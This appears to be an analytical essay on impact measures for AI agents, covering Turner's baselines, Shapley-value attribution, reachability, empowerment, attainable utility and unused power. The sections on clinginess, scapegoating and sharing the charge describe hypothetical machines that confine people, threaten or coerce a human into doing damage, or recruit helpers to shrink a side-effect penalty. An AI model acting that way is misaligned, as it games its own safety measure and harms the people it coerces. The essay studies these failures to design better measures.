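| Charge to the machine | | The push and the breakage | The push only |

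He also tried repairing the inaction baseline by having the machine stay idle while the human behaves as if the machine had carried out its plan. This allows for the human's freedom to respond, and it works if earlier acts don't affect what anyone can do later. It fails for the vase because, in this baseline, the human swings at a vase that is still out of reach. Nothing breaks, so the machine is still held responsible for the actual breakage. The machine's push made the human's act possible, and changing the human's behaviour in the baseline can't make up for the missing push.

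The stepwise baseline needs one more condition. Suppose the machine pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. If the plan stopped after the push, the vase would smash, so the comparison at that step includes a broken vase. Turner therefore penalizes only effects that also occur when the machine completes its plan.

Turner continues both simulations past the step in question, as Krakovna and colleagues do, to catch delayed effects such as the one in the case of the vase on the moving belt. But the human then breaks the vase in the simulation with the push and can't in the one without it. The breakage is therefore attributed to the machine again, unless the simulation lets the belt run but leaves out what the human does next.

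So the machine has to know which later events are choices. Turner assumes that it can identify every relevant agent, and he admits that this would be difficult to ensure. Under that assumption the stepwise baseline does much the same as Hart and Honoré's principle, but the designer has to supply the list of people whose choices break the chain. (A machine that builds a second machine could try to have it added to the list.)

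### Clinginess and scapegoating

A machine is clingy, in Turner's sense, if it stops other people, as well as itself, from having effects. The inaction baseline encourages this. If a machine mends the lock on a sluice gate and leaves Ben a key, whatever Ben does with the key counts as the machine's effect. The plan with the least measured impact might therefore be to mend the lock and confine Ben so that he can't use the key.

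An early reader of Turner's proposal doubted this, because confining people is itself a large effect and a machine penalized for it might avoid influencing people more than necessary. Turner answered that he did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the machine a strong incentive to offset it. Much depends on which effects the designer counts. If the penalty covers only things like flooded fields and broken vases, Ben's afternoon in the shed adds nothing to it.

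Excusing the machine from responsibility for other people's choices creates the opposite problem, known as scapegoating. Suppose the machine wants the vase broken and would receive a penalty of 1 for breaking it. If it gets the human to break it instead, the penalty for the breakage is 0. Turner says the machine could do this by threatening the human with something terrible, or by coercing him more directly if it can interfere with his mind or body. He thought the trade-off might be fundamental. If designers hold the machine responsible for everything that follows from its actions, it has a reason to take away people's autonomy, and if they excuse it from what people choose, they are assuming that it won't corrupt those choices.

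The law avoids the worst of this with two rules. Under the first, Ben's choice breaks the causal chain, so Ana need not lock him up to avoid being the cause of whatever he does. Under the second, complicity, she is still liable if she gave him the key to get the field flooded. Neither of Turner's baselines accounts for what the machine was trying to achieve. A designer who could inspect its planning might ask whether it would still have pushed the vase if it had predicted that the human would leave the vase alone. If not, the breakage was part of the reason for the push. The question is factual, though perhaps hard to answer for a large system.

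### Telling coercion from influence

Turner ended less hopeful than he began. He could see no way to distinguish, without value judgements, between a machine forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase and a machine doing something after which a person decides, for whatever reason, to break it.

A threat at gunpoint seems possible to distinguish from an ordinary offer. If Ana hands Ben a key, he can put it in a drawer and be no worse off than if she had done nothing. If she points a gun at him, every choice he has left is worse, by his own preferences, than what he would have had without her. So we could say that a threat, unlike an ordinary offer, leaves a person worse off than the inaction baseline. This definition uses Ben's values as data but doesn't require the designer to supply any.

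Comparing a proposal with what would have happened without it fails as a test of coercion when that baseline is unfair. Suppose Ana owes Ben £500 in wages and does not intend to pay. She tells him he can have the money if he opens the gate. She has improved his position compared with saying nothing, yet most people would say she is using his own money to put improper pressure on him. Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1969 about a slave whose owner beats him every morning and proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does as he asks. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. We need to know what one person owes the other before we can classify either case as coercion.

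Deception can be just as hard to identify. If a machine tells Ben the channel is dry when it is full, we can check that the statement is false. But a machine could also tell him only true things, chosen so that he will open the gate. Any adviser has to leave something out, so whether the machine left out too much depends on what Ben was entitled to know.

Turner's doubt therefore seems right about the boundary as a whole, but too strong about the plainest threats and lies. Being able to define those plain cases helps a designer less than it helps a judge. Most people who come before a court did not plan their conduct around its definitions, but a machine that searches for the most efficient plan would tend to find the kinds of pressure that the definition missed.

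### Sharing the charge

Turner had a hunch that a better formula might use something equivalent to the Shapley value, but he did not work one out. The Shapley value divides a joint result among the people who produced it. Each person's share is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every possible order in which the people could join one at a time.

Let v be the amount of flooding a group can produce, where 1 is the whole field. Without Ben, Ana has a key but doesn't turn it, so v(Ana) = 0. Without Ana, Ben has no key, so v(Ben) = 0. Together they flood the field, so v(Ana, Ben) = 1.

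| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Ben, then Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value charges Ana and Ben with half the flood each, and its charges always add up to exactly the harm that occurred. The inaction baseline, applied to each of them separately, would charge both with the whole flood, for a total of two floods. The stepwise baseline, with Ben's choice left out of Ana's comparison, would charge Ben with the whole flood and Ana with nothing.

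It also takes account of how easily Ben could have managed without her. Suppose he had a 60 per cent chance of finding another key and would certainly have used it. Then v(Ben) = 0.6, and the shares become

Ana: ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2  
Ben: ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 1 = 0.8

These shares apply once a flood has occurred. In the original case, if we assessed Ana on Monday, when Ben is only 2 per cent likely to use the key, her expected share would be 0.02 × ½, or 0.01. If Ben were 90 per cent likely to use it, her expected share would be 0.45.

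Splitting the penalty reduces both of Turner's problems but doesn't eliminate them. A machine that gets a person to do the damage still halves its penalty, and one that locks the person up first still avoids the other half. A machine can reduce its penalty further by involving more people. If a plan involves the machine and nine willing helpers, and needs all of them to succeed, the machine's share is a tenth.

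The split in the first table is also equal because the Shapley value must give equal shares to contributors whose roles in v are interchangeable. The key and the turning of it are interchangeable in this sense because both are necessary, like the match and the oxygen. The equal shares reflect that Ana and Ben were both needed, but not that Ana made the act possible and Ben performed it.

The formula also doesn't account for coercion. If Ana cannot open the gate herself and forces Ben to do it at gunpoint, the flood still requires both of them, so the formula still assigns each of them half the harm. To assign all of it to Ana, we have to stop counting Ben as a contributor and treat him as part of the mechanism, like the water. Presumably we should do the same if he is six years old, or if she has falsely told him that the channel is dry. Before applying the formula, then, someone has to decide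 whose choices were free enough to count.

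## Measuring ability separately from outcomes

The Shapley value divides responsibility for a flood among the people who caused it. If Ben never uses Ana's key, there is no flood to assign responsibility for, but the key has still changed what he could do. To measure that change, we need a measure of Ben's ability on Monday that doesn't depend on what he does on Friday.

Researchers on artificial agents have proposed several measures of ability. They describe the world as a set of states, list the actions an agent can take in each state, and give the probabilities of the states each action can lead to. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An agent follows only one policy, but a measure of ability takes the maximum over all the policies it could follow, so the measure doesn't depend on which one it actually follows.

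### Reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define how reachable a state y is from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over whatever is left to chance, and the maximum is over policies. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes slow routes count for less. Suppose Ben has the key and needs three steps to flood the field: he fetches the key, walks to the gate and turns the key. If γ is 0.9, the flood has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter and reachability is his best chance of ever flooding the field, which is 1. Without a key, reachability is 0 in both cases.

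To score an act, we compare the state it leads to with a baseline state. The simplest measure, how hard it would be to get from the new state back to the baseline, is too crude. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' small grid worlds, an agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box aside, or it can take a shorter route and push the box into a corner, where it will stay permanently. Neither push can be undone exactly, because the box can't be moved out of the corner, and an agent that pushes the other box position back ends up on the opposite side of the box. Both pushes therefore get the maximum score of 1, and an agent given this penalty took the shorter route. Breaking one vase also gets the maximum score, so breaking a hundred scores no worse.

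Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, averages over every state y that the world could be in:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) × Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where s is the state after the act, s′ is the baseline and n is the number of states. A box in the corner puts more states out of reach than a box pushed aside, so it scores higher, and agents that paid this penalty took the longer route.

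Because of the zero inside the formula, relative reachability counts only losses. When Ben gets a key and loses nothing, every term is zero, so the measure misses enabling acts that only add options. Krakovna and colleagues treat this as an adjustable choice, since one can replace the truncated difference with an absolute one to count gains as well.

Reachability also ignores every downside of reaching a state except the time it takes. If Ben could flood the field only by wrecking his own house, the flood would be just as reachable. The average gives every state the same weight, including states nobody cares about.

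### Empowerment

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, took a different approach, based on the theory of communication. They treated an agent's actions as a signal that it sends through the world to its own sensors. If A is the agent's sequence of actions and S is what it later senses, the information that S carries about A is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]

and empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) that the agent could produce by choosing the probabilities p(a) of its actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel and measure it in bits.

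Suppose Ben wants to use the field to send himself a message. If he has no key, the field will be dry on Friday whatever he does, so it can't carry a message and his empowerment is 0 bits. If he has a key, he can flood the field for "yes" or leave it dry for "no", so his empowerment is 1 bit. An agent that can reliably bring about any of n distinguishable outcomes has log₂ n bits of empowerment. Unreliability lowers empowerment. If the lock jams half the time and Ben has one try, a dry field might mean that he left the gate alone or that he tried and failed, so his empowerment falls to about 0.32 bits.

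Ben's habits do not affect this measure. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) explain that measuring an agent's potential means ignoring how it actually behaves, as if its controller had been removed and only its body were left to study. They distinguish this potential flow of information from the actual flow, which can be much smaller. If Ben is 1 per cent likely to turn the key, the formula for I(A; S) gives about 0.08 bits at his real probabilities, although he could produce 1 bit.

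Empowerment is defined by what reaches the agent's sensors, so it leaves out anything the agent can do but never perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the result, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could observe it. Klyubin and colleagues also imagine an agent that lives in complete darkness. Selection for empowerment would tend to remove its eyes. If the agent could produce a flash and see it, however, it would keep both its eyes and the ability to flash, even if the flash had no use. Empowerment is also measured over a fixed number of steps. If Ben lives two days' walk from the gate, his empowerment over one day does not include the flood.

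Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can choose among, but not which ones. This is a bigger gap for anyone interested in enabling. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could replace one set of reachable states with another of the same size without changing empowerment. If Ana takes back Ben's key to the gate and gives him a key to the chapel, his empowerment is still 1 bit.

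*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of the same problem. A person has one of four goals, and a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work. The first set is a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. At each of three steps the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second set lets the person reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot trying to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the switches, even though the person can't use them to reach any of the goals.

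Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score based on how attainable the person's goals were. The average rank correlation was a moderate 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. The simulation's design made agreement more likely, since every outcome was one of the person's possible goals and there were no useless switches.

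### Attainable utility

Turner's attempt to assign blame for a broken vase ended in the trade-off between clinginess and scapegoating, and he concluded that he had been wrong to look for effects on the world. He proposed measuring impact as a change in an agent's ability to achieve goals. A goal here is a function u that scores every possible course of events between 0 and 1. The attainable utility of an act a, written Q(u, a), is the highest expected score on u that the agent could get over some number of further steps if it did a now. Turner compares a score to the money you have, and an attainable score to the money you could make in a year if you tried.

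The penalty for an act is

Penalty(a) = Σ w(u) × |Q(u, a) − Q(u, nothing)|

where w(u) is the weight given to goal u. In its ideal form the sum runs over every goal that a computer program could score, with more weight on goals that have shorter programs. In practice a designer uses a short list. A later version, which Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, set out beside the other measures, divides the total change by the sum of the attainable scores after doing nothing, so that it doesn't matter what units the scores are in. Relative reachability is a close relative of this penalty. If there is one goal for each state, scoring 1 for getting there, the main remaining difference is that Turner counts gains as well as losses.

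Turner works through an example with a small grid. The agent has a bucket of paint beside it and a closet with a one-way door below it. It can do nothing, knock over the bucket, which paints the next square, or enter the closet and never come out. Four goals each have a weight of ¼, and the table shows the best score on each goal after each act.

| Goal | Nothing | Paint | Enter closet |
|---|---|---|---|
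| The square has paint on it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The square has no paint on it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent is in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent is outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | ¼ | ½ |

After doing nothing, the agent could still achieve any one of the four goals, though not all of them together. Painting makes one goal impossible, so the penalty is ¼ × |1 − 0| = ¼. Entering the closet makes two impossible, because the agent can no longer get out or reach the bucket, so the penalty is ½. (Dividing by the sum of the scores after doing nothing, which is 4, gives the same two penalties.) When painting is the agent's task, Turner doubles the penalties and subtracts them from the task score. Painting then scores 1 − ½ = ½, doing nothing scores 0 and entering the closet scores −1, so the agent paints the square and then stops.

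Entering the closet gets the larger penalty, even though it leaves the square unchanged, because it rules out more of what the agent could have done afterward. The penalties also depend on which goals are on the list. If Turner had left out the goal of keeping the square free of paint, painting it would have had a penalty of 0.

To compare the three measures, suppose the week can end in one of three ways: the field is dry and the chapel is locked, the field is flooded, or the chapel is open. Each ending is both a state and a goal that scores 1, and there is no discounting.

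| Event | Relative reachability | Change in empowerment | Attainable-utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, who has no keys, gets one to the gate | 0 | +1 bit | ⅓ |
| Ben swaps his gate key for a chapel key | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ |
| Ana, who has no chapel key, pulls out the wedge | ⅓ | −1 bit | ⅓ |

Relative reachability misses the new key, and empowerment misses the swap. Attainable utility responds to all three events, but it gives the new key and the pulled wedge the same score because the absolute value drops the sign. To tell whether an act made something possible or ruled it out, we have to look at the attainable scores themselves.

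Each row is also about one person's ability. Naiff and Goel call reachability and attainable utility "indexical" because both are defined by what a particular agent can attain. Turner measures the agent's own ability and assumes it is a proxy for ours.

### Best performance and likely performance

Taking a maximum over policies can credit people with abilities they don't seem to have. In the example of the hundred unlabelled keys, one of Ben's possible policies is to try the thirty-seventh key, which opens the gate. By all three measures, he could already flood the field before Ana told him which key fits, and her telling him did not increase his ability.

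*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities of each action's outcomes, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. We can make the same distinction for reachability. Based on Ben's beliefs, his best chance of opening the gate in one try is 0.01, which rises to 1 when Ana tells him which key opens it. Objective reachability fits the statement "he could have turned that key", and subjective reachability fits "he could not have opened the gate on purpose".

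Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead measure capability without assuming perfect performance. For each goal, they ask how likely a person would be to attain it if that person pursued it as he or she actually would. If Ben would drop the key in the channel one time in five, his best achievable chance of a flood is still 1, but his capability is 0.8. This is close to a numerical version of the conditional analysis of ability.

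### Adding a measure of what happens

None of these figures tells the farmer how worried to be. For that we need the actual effect, and Naiff and Goel review a proposal that comes close to it. It counts an act as low-impact if future events are about as probable given the act as they are given inaction. We can turn this into a number by listing outcomes g, exactly one of which will occur, and calculating

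T(a) = ½ × Σ |P(g | a) − P(g | nothing)|

with probabilities that reflect how everyone will really behave. T is 0 if the act leaves every probability alone and 1 if it replaces one set of outcomes with an entirely different set. For the enabling effect, we can use V, the best chance of an outcome that a given person could achieve, and calculate V(a) − V(nothing). Both ingredients come from published measures, but the pairing of V with T does not, and it carries only as much authority as the examples give it. Its nearest published relative is probably the comparison that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make between a person's empowerment and the information their real behaviour generates.

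In case B, if Ben is 1 per cent likely to use the key, the enabling effect is 1 − 0 = 1. The outcomes are a flooded field and a dry one, so the actual effect is

T = ½ × (|0.01 − 0| + |0.99 − 1|) = 0.01

which is a hundredth of the enabling effect.

The outcomes on the list must be chosen carefully. If each outcome were a complete arrangement of atoms and we could predict them all, every act would have an actual effect of 1. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which disturbs the weather, delays somebody's conception by a few seconds and so changes who is born. They conclude that a measure of impact should count only effects that someone could predict. Choosing outcomes by the size of the physical change doesn't work either. They describe an AI system whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Measured by the mass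 displaced, this would be a far larger effect than killing every human being.

### Four combinations

An act can change ability and outcomes by very different amounts, in either direction. Suppose anyone passing a lamp in a lane can switch it on or off, and Ana switches it on at dusk. This raises the chance that it will be on at nine o'clock from 5 per cent to 95 per cent, so the actual effect is 0.9. But anyone can still have the lamp on or off at nine, whichever they want, so nobody's best chance of either has changed.

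| Act | Enabling effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives Ben a key that he is 1% likely to use | Large: his best chance of a flood goes from 0 to 1 | Small: 0.01 |
| Ana gives Ben a key that he is 95% likely to use | Large: his best chance of a flood goes from 0 to 1 | Large: 0.95 |
| Ana switches on the lamp | Small: everyone's best chance of either state stays at 1 | Large: 0.9 |
| Ana gives Ben a spare copy of a key he already has | Small: his best chance of a flood stays at 1 | Small: 0 |

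With discounting, the lamp has a slight enabling effect. If γ is 0.9, the reachability of a dark lane is 1 before Ana touches the switch and 0.9 afterwards, because someone now has to take a step to make the lane dark again.

If an act makes an outcome possible for the first time, its actual effect on that outcome can't be larger than its enabling effect. Ben's real behaviour is one of the policies that the maximum ranges over, so the real chance of a flood can't be greater than the best chance he could achieve. If his best chance without the key was zero, the real chance was zero too, so the key can't raise the real chance by more than it raises his best chance. This limit doesn't apply to the lamp, because people could already have had it on or off before Ana came along. How often the actual effect falls far short of the limit depends on why people leave options unused, which the formulas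 here don't cover.

### No free attainable utility

Turner's "no free attainable utility" theorem states that if an act a changes the attainable score on the agent's own goal u*, compared with doing nothing, then a also changes the attainable score on at least one other goal. This may seem to rule out acts like switching on the lamp.

Turner argued informally that if a raises the attainable score on u*, it also raises the attainable score on some other goal. The agent can always choose its later actions freely, so a must raise the attainable score on u* by making some favourable observation more likely, and some other goal also gives that observation a high score.

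A slightly longer proof avoids having to find the observation:

1. Let δ be the size of the change, so that δ = |Q(u*, a) − Q(u*, nothing)|, which is greater than 0.
2. Take any other goal v, and mix a little of it with u* to make a new goal, u = (1 − ε)u* + εv. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so u and u* never differ by more than ε on any course of events.
3. Every policy's expected score on u is therefore within ε of its expected score on u*. The same goes for the best policy, so Q(u, a) and Q(u, nothing) are each within ε of the corresponding figures for u*.
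4. The act must then change the attainable score on u by at least δ − 2ε. If we choose ε smaller than δ/2, this is greater than 0.

Since Turner's full set contains every goal that a program can score, it contains u as long as ε is an ordinary fraction.

The proof shows that the theorem guarantees an effect only on goals that are near copies of the agent's own. For example, if an agent wants the field flooded, an act that helps it will also help an agent that wants the field flooded and has a faint preference for fine weather. The theorem doesn't establish anything about goals unlike u*, or about whether a gain for one goal is a loss for another, though its name might suggest such a trade-off. It also doesn't guarantee that any of the affected goals will be on the short list that a designer uses.

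More importantly, the theorem assumes a change in ability, so it does not apply to acts that change what happens but do not change the agent's attainable score. In the grid example, the best score for having paint on the square is 1 whether the agent paints it now or waits, so the theorem does not apply to the act that performs the agent's task. Painting gets its penalty of ¼ because the list of goals includes the opposite goal. Likewise, someone who wants the lamp on at nine can have it on at nine whether or not Ana has already touched the switch.

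### Goals about whole histories

The main objection to the lamp's place in the table comes from a different kind of goal. The enabling effect was zero because we asked only about nine o'clock. But somebody might have wanted the lane to stay dark all evening, perhaps to watch the stars. Once Ana turns the lamp on, that person can no longer have a completely dark evening, even though anyone can turn the lamp off again.

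This generalises to every act. For any act a, one possible goal is that the agent never do a. The attainable score for this goal is 1 if the agent does nothing now and 0 once it has done a. Another possible goal is that the agent do a at this moment, which it can achieve only by doing a now. If both goals count, then merely performing an act always changes what the agent can attain, so no act can have an actual effect without also having an enabling effect.

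Counting goals in this way also makes the measure useless for comparing acts. In the grid example, the agent has three actions, so over three steps it has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sequences of actions, assuming it can go through the motions of painting even inside the closet. Suppose each sequence is a separate goal and all have equal weight. If the agent starts by painting, 9 of the 27 are still attainable. If it starts by doing nothing, a different 9 are. Painting therefore changes the attainable score on 18 of the 27 goals, for a penalty of ⅔. Entering the closet gets the same penalty, whereas on Turner's list of four goals the penalties for the two acts were ¼ and ½.

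Turner's goals score whole histories, but his formula avoids most of this problem by counting only what happens after the agent has finished its plan. If the agent flipped a switch earlier, the flip affects the score only through whatever traces it has left, such as a lamp that is now on and that someone can turn off.

A measure that starts late ignores earlier events, but people do care about histories. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goals over whole trajectories because some goals, such as never entering a room or eating an apple after finishing the coffee, depend on more than the state of things at one moment. The farmer may want his field not to flood at any time this year. If the field floods in March and drains before measurement starts, a measure that looks only forward will treat that goal as still achievable.

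We still have to make this choice if we talk about states instead of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a goal about a path becomes a goal about a state if each state includes a record of how the world got there. No state can then recur, so every step, and even standing still, puts some states permanently out of reach. Whether switching on a lamp is reversible therefore depends on how much of the past the modeller includes in each state.

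Turner conjectured that a random set of goals would be enough for a sufficiently capable agent, because some things, such as energy, help with almost any goal, so a gain in them would show up in almost any set. This is plausible for electricity or money, but much less so for a key to one sluice gate. If we measure Ben's ability with two goals, a flooded field and a dry one, the key scores ½. If we use a thousand equally weighted goals and only one depends on the gate, it scores 0.001, even though the key raises his best chance of flooding the field from 0 to 1 in both cases.

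## Large abilities with small effects

We assumed, for illustration, that Ben had a 1 per cent chance of using the key, which made its enabling effect a hundred times its actual effect. To tell when a real option would have little effect, we need to know how an option changes what happens.

### How an option can make a difference

We can compare two versions of the coming year, one in which Ana hands Ben a key to the gate and one in which she does nothing. Chance events turn out the same way in both, including the weather and any random moods that affect Ben's decisions. If the two years still end differently, there must be a first moment at which they differ, apart from Ben's having a key in one of them. Until then everyone has had the same circumstances and the same luck, so the difference must come from the handover somehow.

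Handing Ben the key can change what happens that year in three ways. First, the handover can have a side effect, apart from giving Ben the option. Perhaps Ana stops to talk and misses her bus, or the key wears a hole in Ben's pocket and he loses his money. Second, Ben can use the key. Third, someone can act differently because Ben has the option. The farmer may see the key on Ben's belt and hire a guard, or Ben himself may stop saving up for bolt cutters. If none of these things happens, the year goes exactly as it would have gone without the handover.

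Let X be the event that Ben exercises the option. Let S and R be the events that a side effect and a reaction, respectively, make a difference to which outcome on our list occurs. Finally, let D be the event that the two years end in different outcomes. D can't happen unless S, X or R does, and the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. So

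P(D) ≤ P(S) + P(X) + P(R)

It remains to connect D with the actual effect. The chance of a flood with the key, minus the chance without it, equals the chance that the field floods only in the year with the key, minus the chance that it floods only in the year without. Both of those are ways for the years to end differently, so the result can't be greater than P(D). The same is true of any group of outcomes, and T, our measure of the actual effect, is the largest difference that any group gives. Therefore

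T ≤ P(S) + P(X) + P(R)

Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a side effect matters, a 2 per cent chance that Ben uses the key, and a 5 per cent chance that the farmer finds out and hires a guard. Then the handover changes the probability of any outcome by at most 7.1 percentage points.

The true change may be much smaller. Ben might use the key on a day when he would otherwise have broken the lock, or the guard might stop him. The bound is also useless if the outcomes are specified down to arrangements of atoms, because some side effect is then certain to matter.

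The argument works even if there is no fact about what Ben would have done with the same luck, as someone who believes in free will might claim. It assumes only that Ben is as likely to do any given thing in one situation as in another when the two don't differ in any way he responds to. We can then pair up the two years so that his choices match.

### An agent that always does what is best for its goal

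The bound doesn't determine how likely Ben is to use the key, but we can say more if he is an ideal maximiser, who always follows a policy with the highest expected score on his goal. Scores again run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that the handover has no side effects and nobody else reacts to it. Let V₀ and V₁ be his best expected scores without and with the key, and suppose V₁ > V₀.

1. Take any policy on which Ben never turns the key. He could have followed it without the key, and because nobody reacts to the key, it would have had the same expected score. So it scores at most V₀.
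2. An optimal policy scores V₁, which is more than V₀. Every optimal policy must therefore have him turn the key in some circumstance.
3. Now alter an optimal policy so that, at the moment when Ben would first have turned the key, he does nothing from then on. The two policies run identically unless that moment comes. If the chance that it comes is p, the alteration costs him at most p, since no score is above 1 or below 0.
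4. The altered policy never uses the key, so by step 1 it scores at most V₀. Hence V₁ − V₀ ≤ p.

The probability that an ideal maximiser will use an option is thus at least as high as the option's value to it on this scale. If a key raises its best expected score from 0 to 1, it will certainly use the key. But if scores run from 0 to M, the last step becomes (V₁ − V₀)/M ≤ p, so a valuable option may rarely be used. For example, a ship's lifeboats might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being needed on a voyage and save 3,000 people if they were. Scored in lives, they are worth 0.3 of a life per voyage, yet the crew will almost certainly not lower them on any given voyage.

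Step 1 can fail if other people react to Ben's having the key, because a policy of never turning it might then score better with the key than without it. For example, Ben might want the farmer to be polite to him, and the farmer might be polite to anyone who has a key. Even then, if Ben is an ideal maximiser and his best expected score rises by V₁ − V₀, his actual average score rises by the same amount. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities of the outcomes must change by at least that much. So on the agent's own goal, the enabling effect is never greater than the actual effect, provided that the list of outcomes is detailed enough to fix the score.

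### Why people leave abilities unused

Ben differs from an ideal maximiser who wants a flood, most obviously because he may not want one. If he doesn't, the key doesn't help him achieve any of his goals. Most of the harmful abilities people have are like this. Almost nobody who drives past a bus queue thinks about steering into it, though any driver could.

A person may have an ability that they would use only in an emergency that never comes. For example, a fire extinguisher greatly improves a cook's chance of putting out a kitchen fire. The size of this enabling effect depends on when we measure it. It is large if we measure it while the pan is burning. But if we measure it on the day the cook buys the extinguisher, with "the house does not burn down" as the goal, it can't be larger than the chance of a fire.

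Ben may also want the field flooded but restrain himself because he has promised to leave the gate alone. We could save the proof by adding promises to his goal, so that keeping his word scores higher than a flood. But if we adjust the goal to fit whatever he does, we can no longer predict what he will do from the claim that he is a maximiser. Finally, he may not know that the key fits, in which case his ability has increased on the objective measure but not on the one that uses his beliefs.

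Some of these reasons last longer than others. One remark from Ana could end Ben's ignorance, and a quarrel could change what he wants. A dry summer might create the emergency, and the promise may lapse when the farmer sells the farm. To predict that an ability will stay unused, we have to predict how long the reason for not using it will last.

### Small chances over many years

Keys last a long time. If Ben is 2 per cent likely to use his each year, and the years are independent, the chance that he uses it at least once in n years is

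1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is about 64 per cent over fifty years. The same reasoning applies when many people hold copies of the key for one year.

Independence between years is a strong assumption. We might give Ben a 2 per cent chance of opening the gate in the first year because we don't know what kind of man he is. Suppose there is an even chance that he would never touch it, and that otherwise he is 4 per cent likely to open it each year. His chance in the first year is still 2 per cent, but the chance that he ever opens it is at most 50 per cent, however many years pass.

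| Period | 2% every year, independently | Even chance of 0% or 4% every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 2% |
| 10 years | 18% | 17% |
| 20 years | 33% | 28% |
| 50 years | 64% | 44% |
| 100 years | 87% | 49% |

In the right-hand column, each year that Ben leaves the gate closed is evidence that he is harmless. After twenty such years, the chance that he opens it the next year has fallen to about 1.2 per cent. In the left-hand column, the chance is still 2 per cent, because we assume that we learn nothing new from his past conduct. Real cases may be worse than either column if the key passes to Ben's heirs, because the earlier record becomes less relevant with each new holder.

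Whether an actual effect is small therefore depends on the period considered. To keep the chance that the key is used at least once in fifty years at 2 per cent, Ana would need someone with only about a 0.04 per cent chance of using it in any given year, assuming the years are independent.

### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a power can matter even if it is never used. On his view, one person dominates another if he can interfere at will in the other's choices. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master lets her do as she likes, but Pettit concludes that she is unfree because she still needs the master's permission. A law that her master could not ignore would free her, even if her daily life stayed the same.

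Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the older liberal view, on which people are unfree only to the extent that others prevent them from acting, or would prevent them. They reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. Kramer imagines a giant who is strong enough to rule his neighbours but has no wish to, and goes to live alone in the hills. It seems odd to say the neighbours have lost their freedom. If the slave's master is more dangerous than the giant, the liberal can say this is because the master is more likely to interfere.

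Pettit answers that if a low probability of interference were enough for freedom, the slave could free herself by flattering her master. Carter and Kramer have a good reply. A slave who has to flatter her master has lost a combination of actions, because she can't both speak her mind and be left alone. We can find that loss by asking what he would do if she stopped flattering him, but not by counting how often he interferes, since the count may be zero.

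Her flattery is a reaction, the R in our bound. So even on the liberal view, a power can have a large actual effect while going unused for years. If the farmer learns about Ben's key and starts lending Ben his tractor, the key has changed what happens even though the gate has stayed shut.

The two sides still disagree about the case in which nobody reacts. Suppose the farmer never hears about the key and Ben would never use it. Pettit has to say that the farmer is still in Ben's power, while his opponents can say that the farmer is as free as before. No observation could settle this, because they agree about every event. Pettit's view is also consistent with the bound, which concerns only what happens, because he holds that a change can matter without affecting what happens.

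### Countries that could build a bomb

States that can build nuclear weapons but have not done so have a large unused ability. Political scientists call this capacity nuclear latency. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, introduced a dataset of enrichment plants, which raise the share of fissile uranium, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel. Either kind of plant can produce the material for a bomb, which is the hardest part to get. They searched the records of all 69 countries that had built a research reactor and required at least two independent sources for each plant. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012, and ten of those countries went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

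On those figures, about two-thirds of the countries that got the option never used it. But the share depends heavily on which countries we count as having had the option. If a research reactor were enough, 59 of 69 countries would have left it unused. Lodgaard, reviewing a later count by Fuhrmann, reports that 13 countries could make fissile material only in laboratory gram quantities, ten could make enough for at least one bomb, and another ten acquired nuclear weapons. By this stricter standard, half of the 20 countries that could clearly have built a bomb did so.

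None of these shares measures how likely a country would be to build a bomb if somebody handed it the capacity, because countries choose to build such plants. Fuhrmann and Tkach classify 22 of the 31 as having done so at least partly for military purposes. Fuhrmann has also said that few countries fully committed to getting a bomb and then stopped short. Most apparent reversals were by countries that had been keeping their options open all along. The argument about maximisers would lead us to expect roughly this, although governments are not ideal maximisers, and war and inspections stopped Iraq.

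### How others respond to an unbuilt weapon

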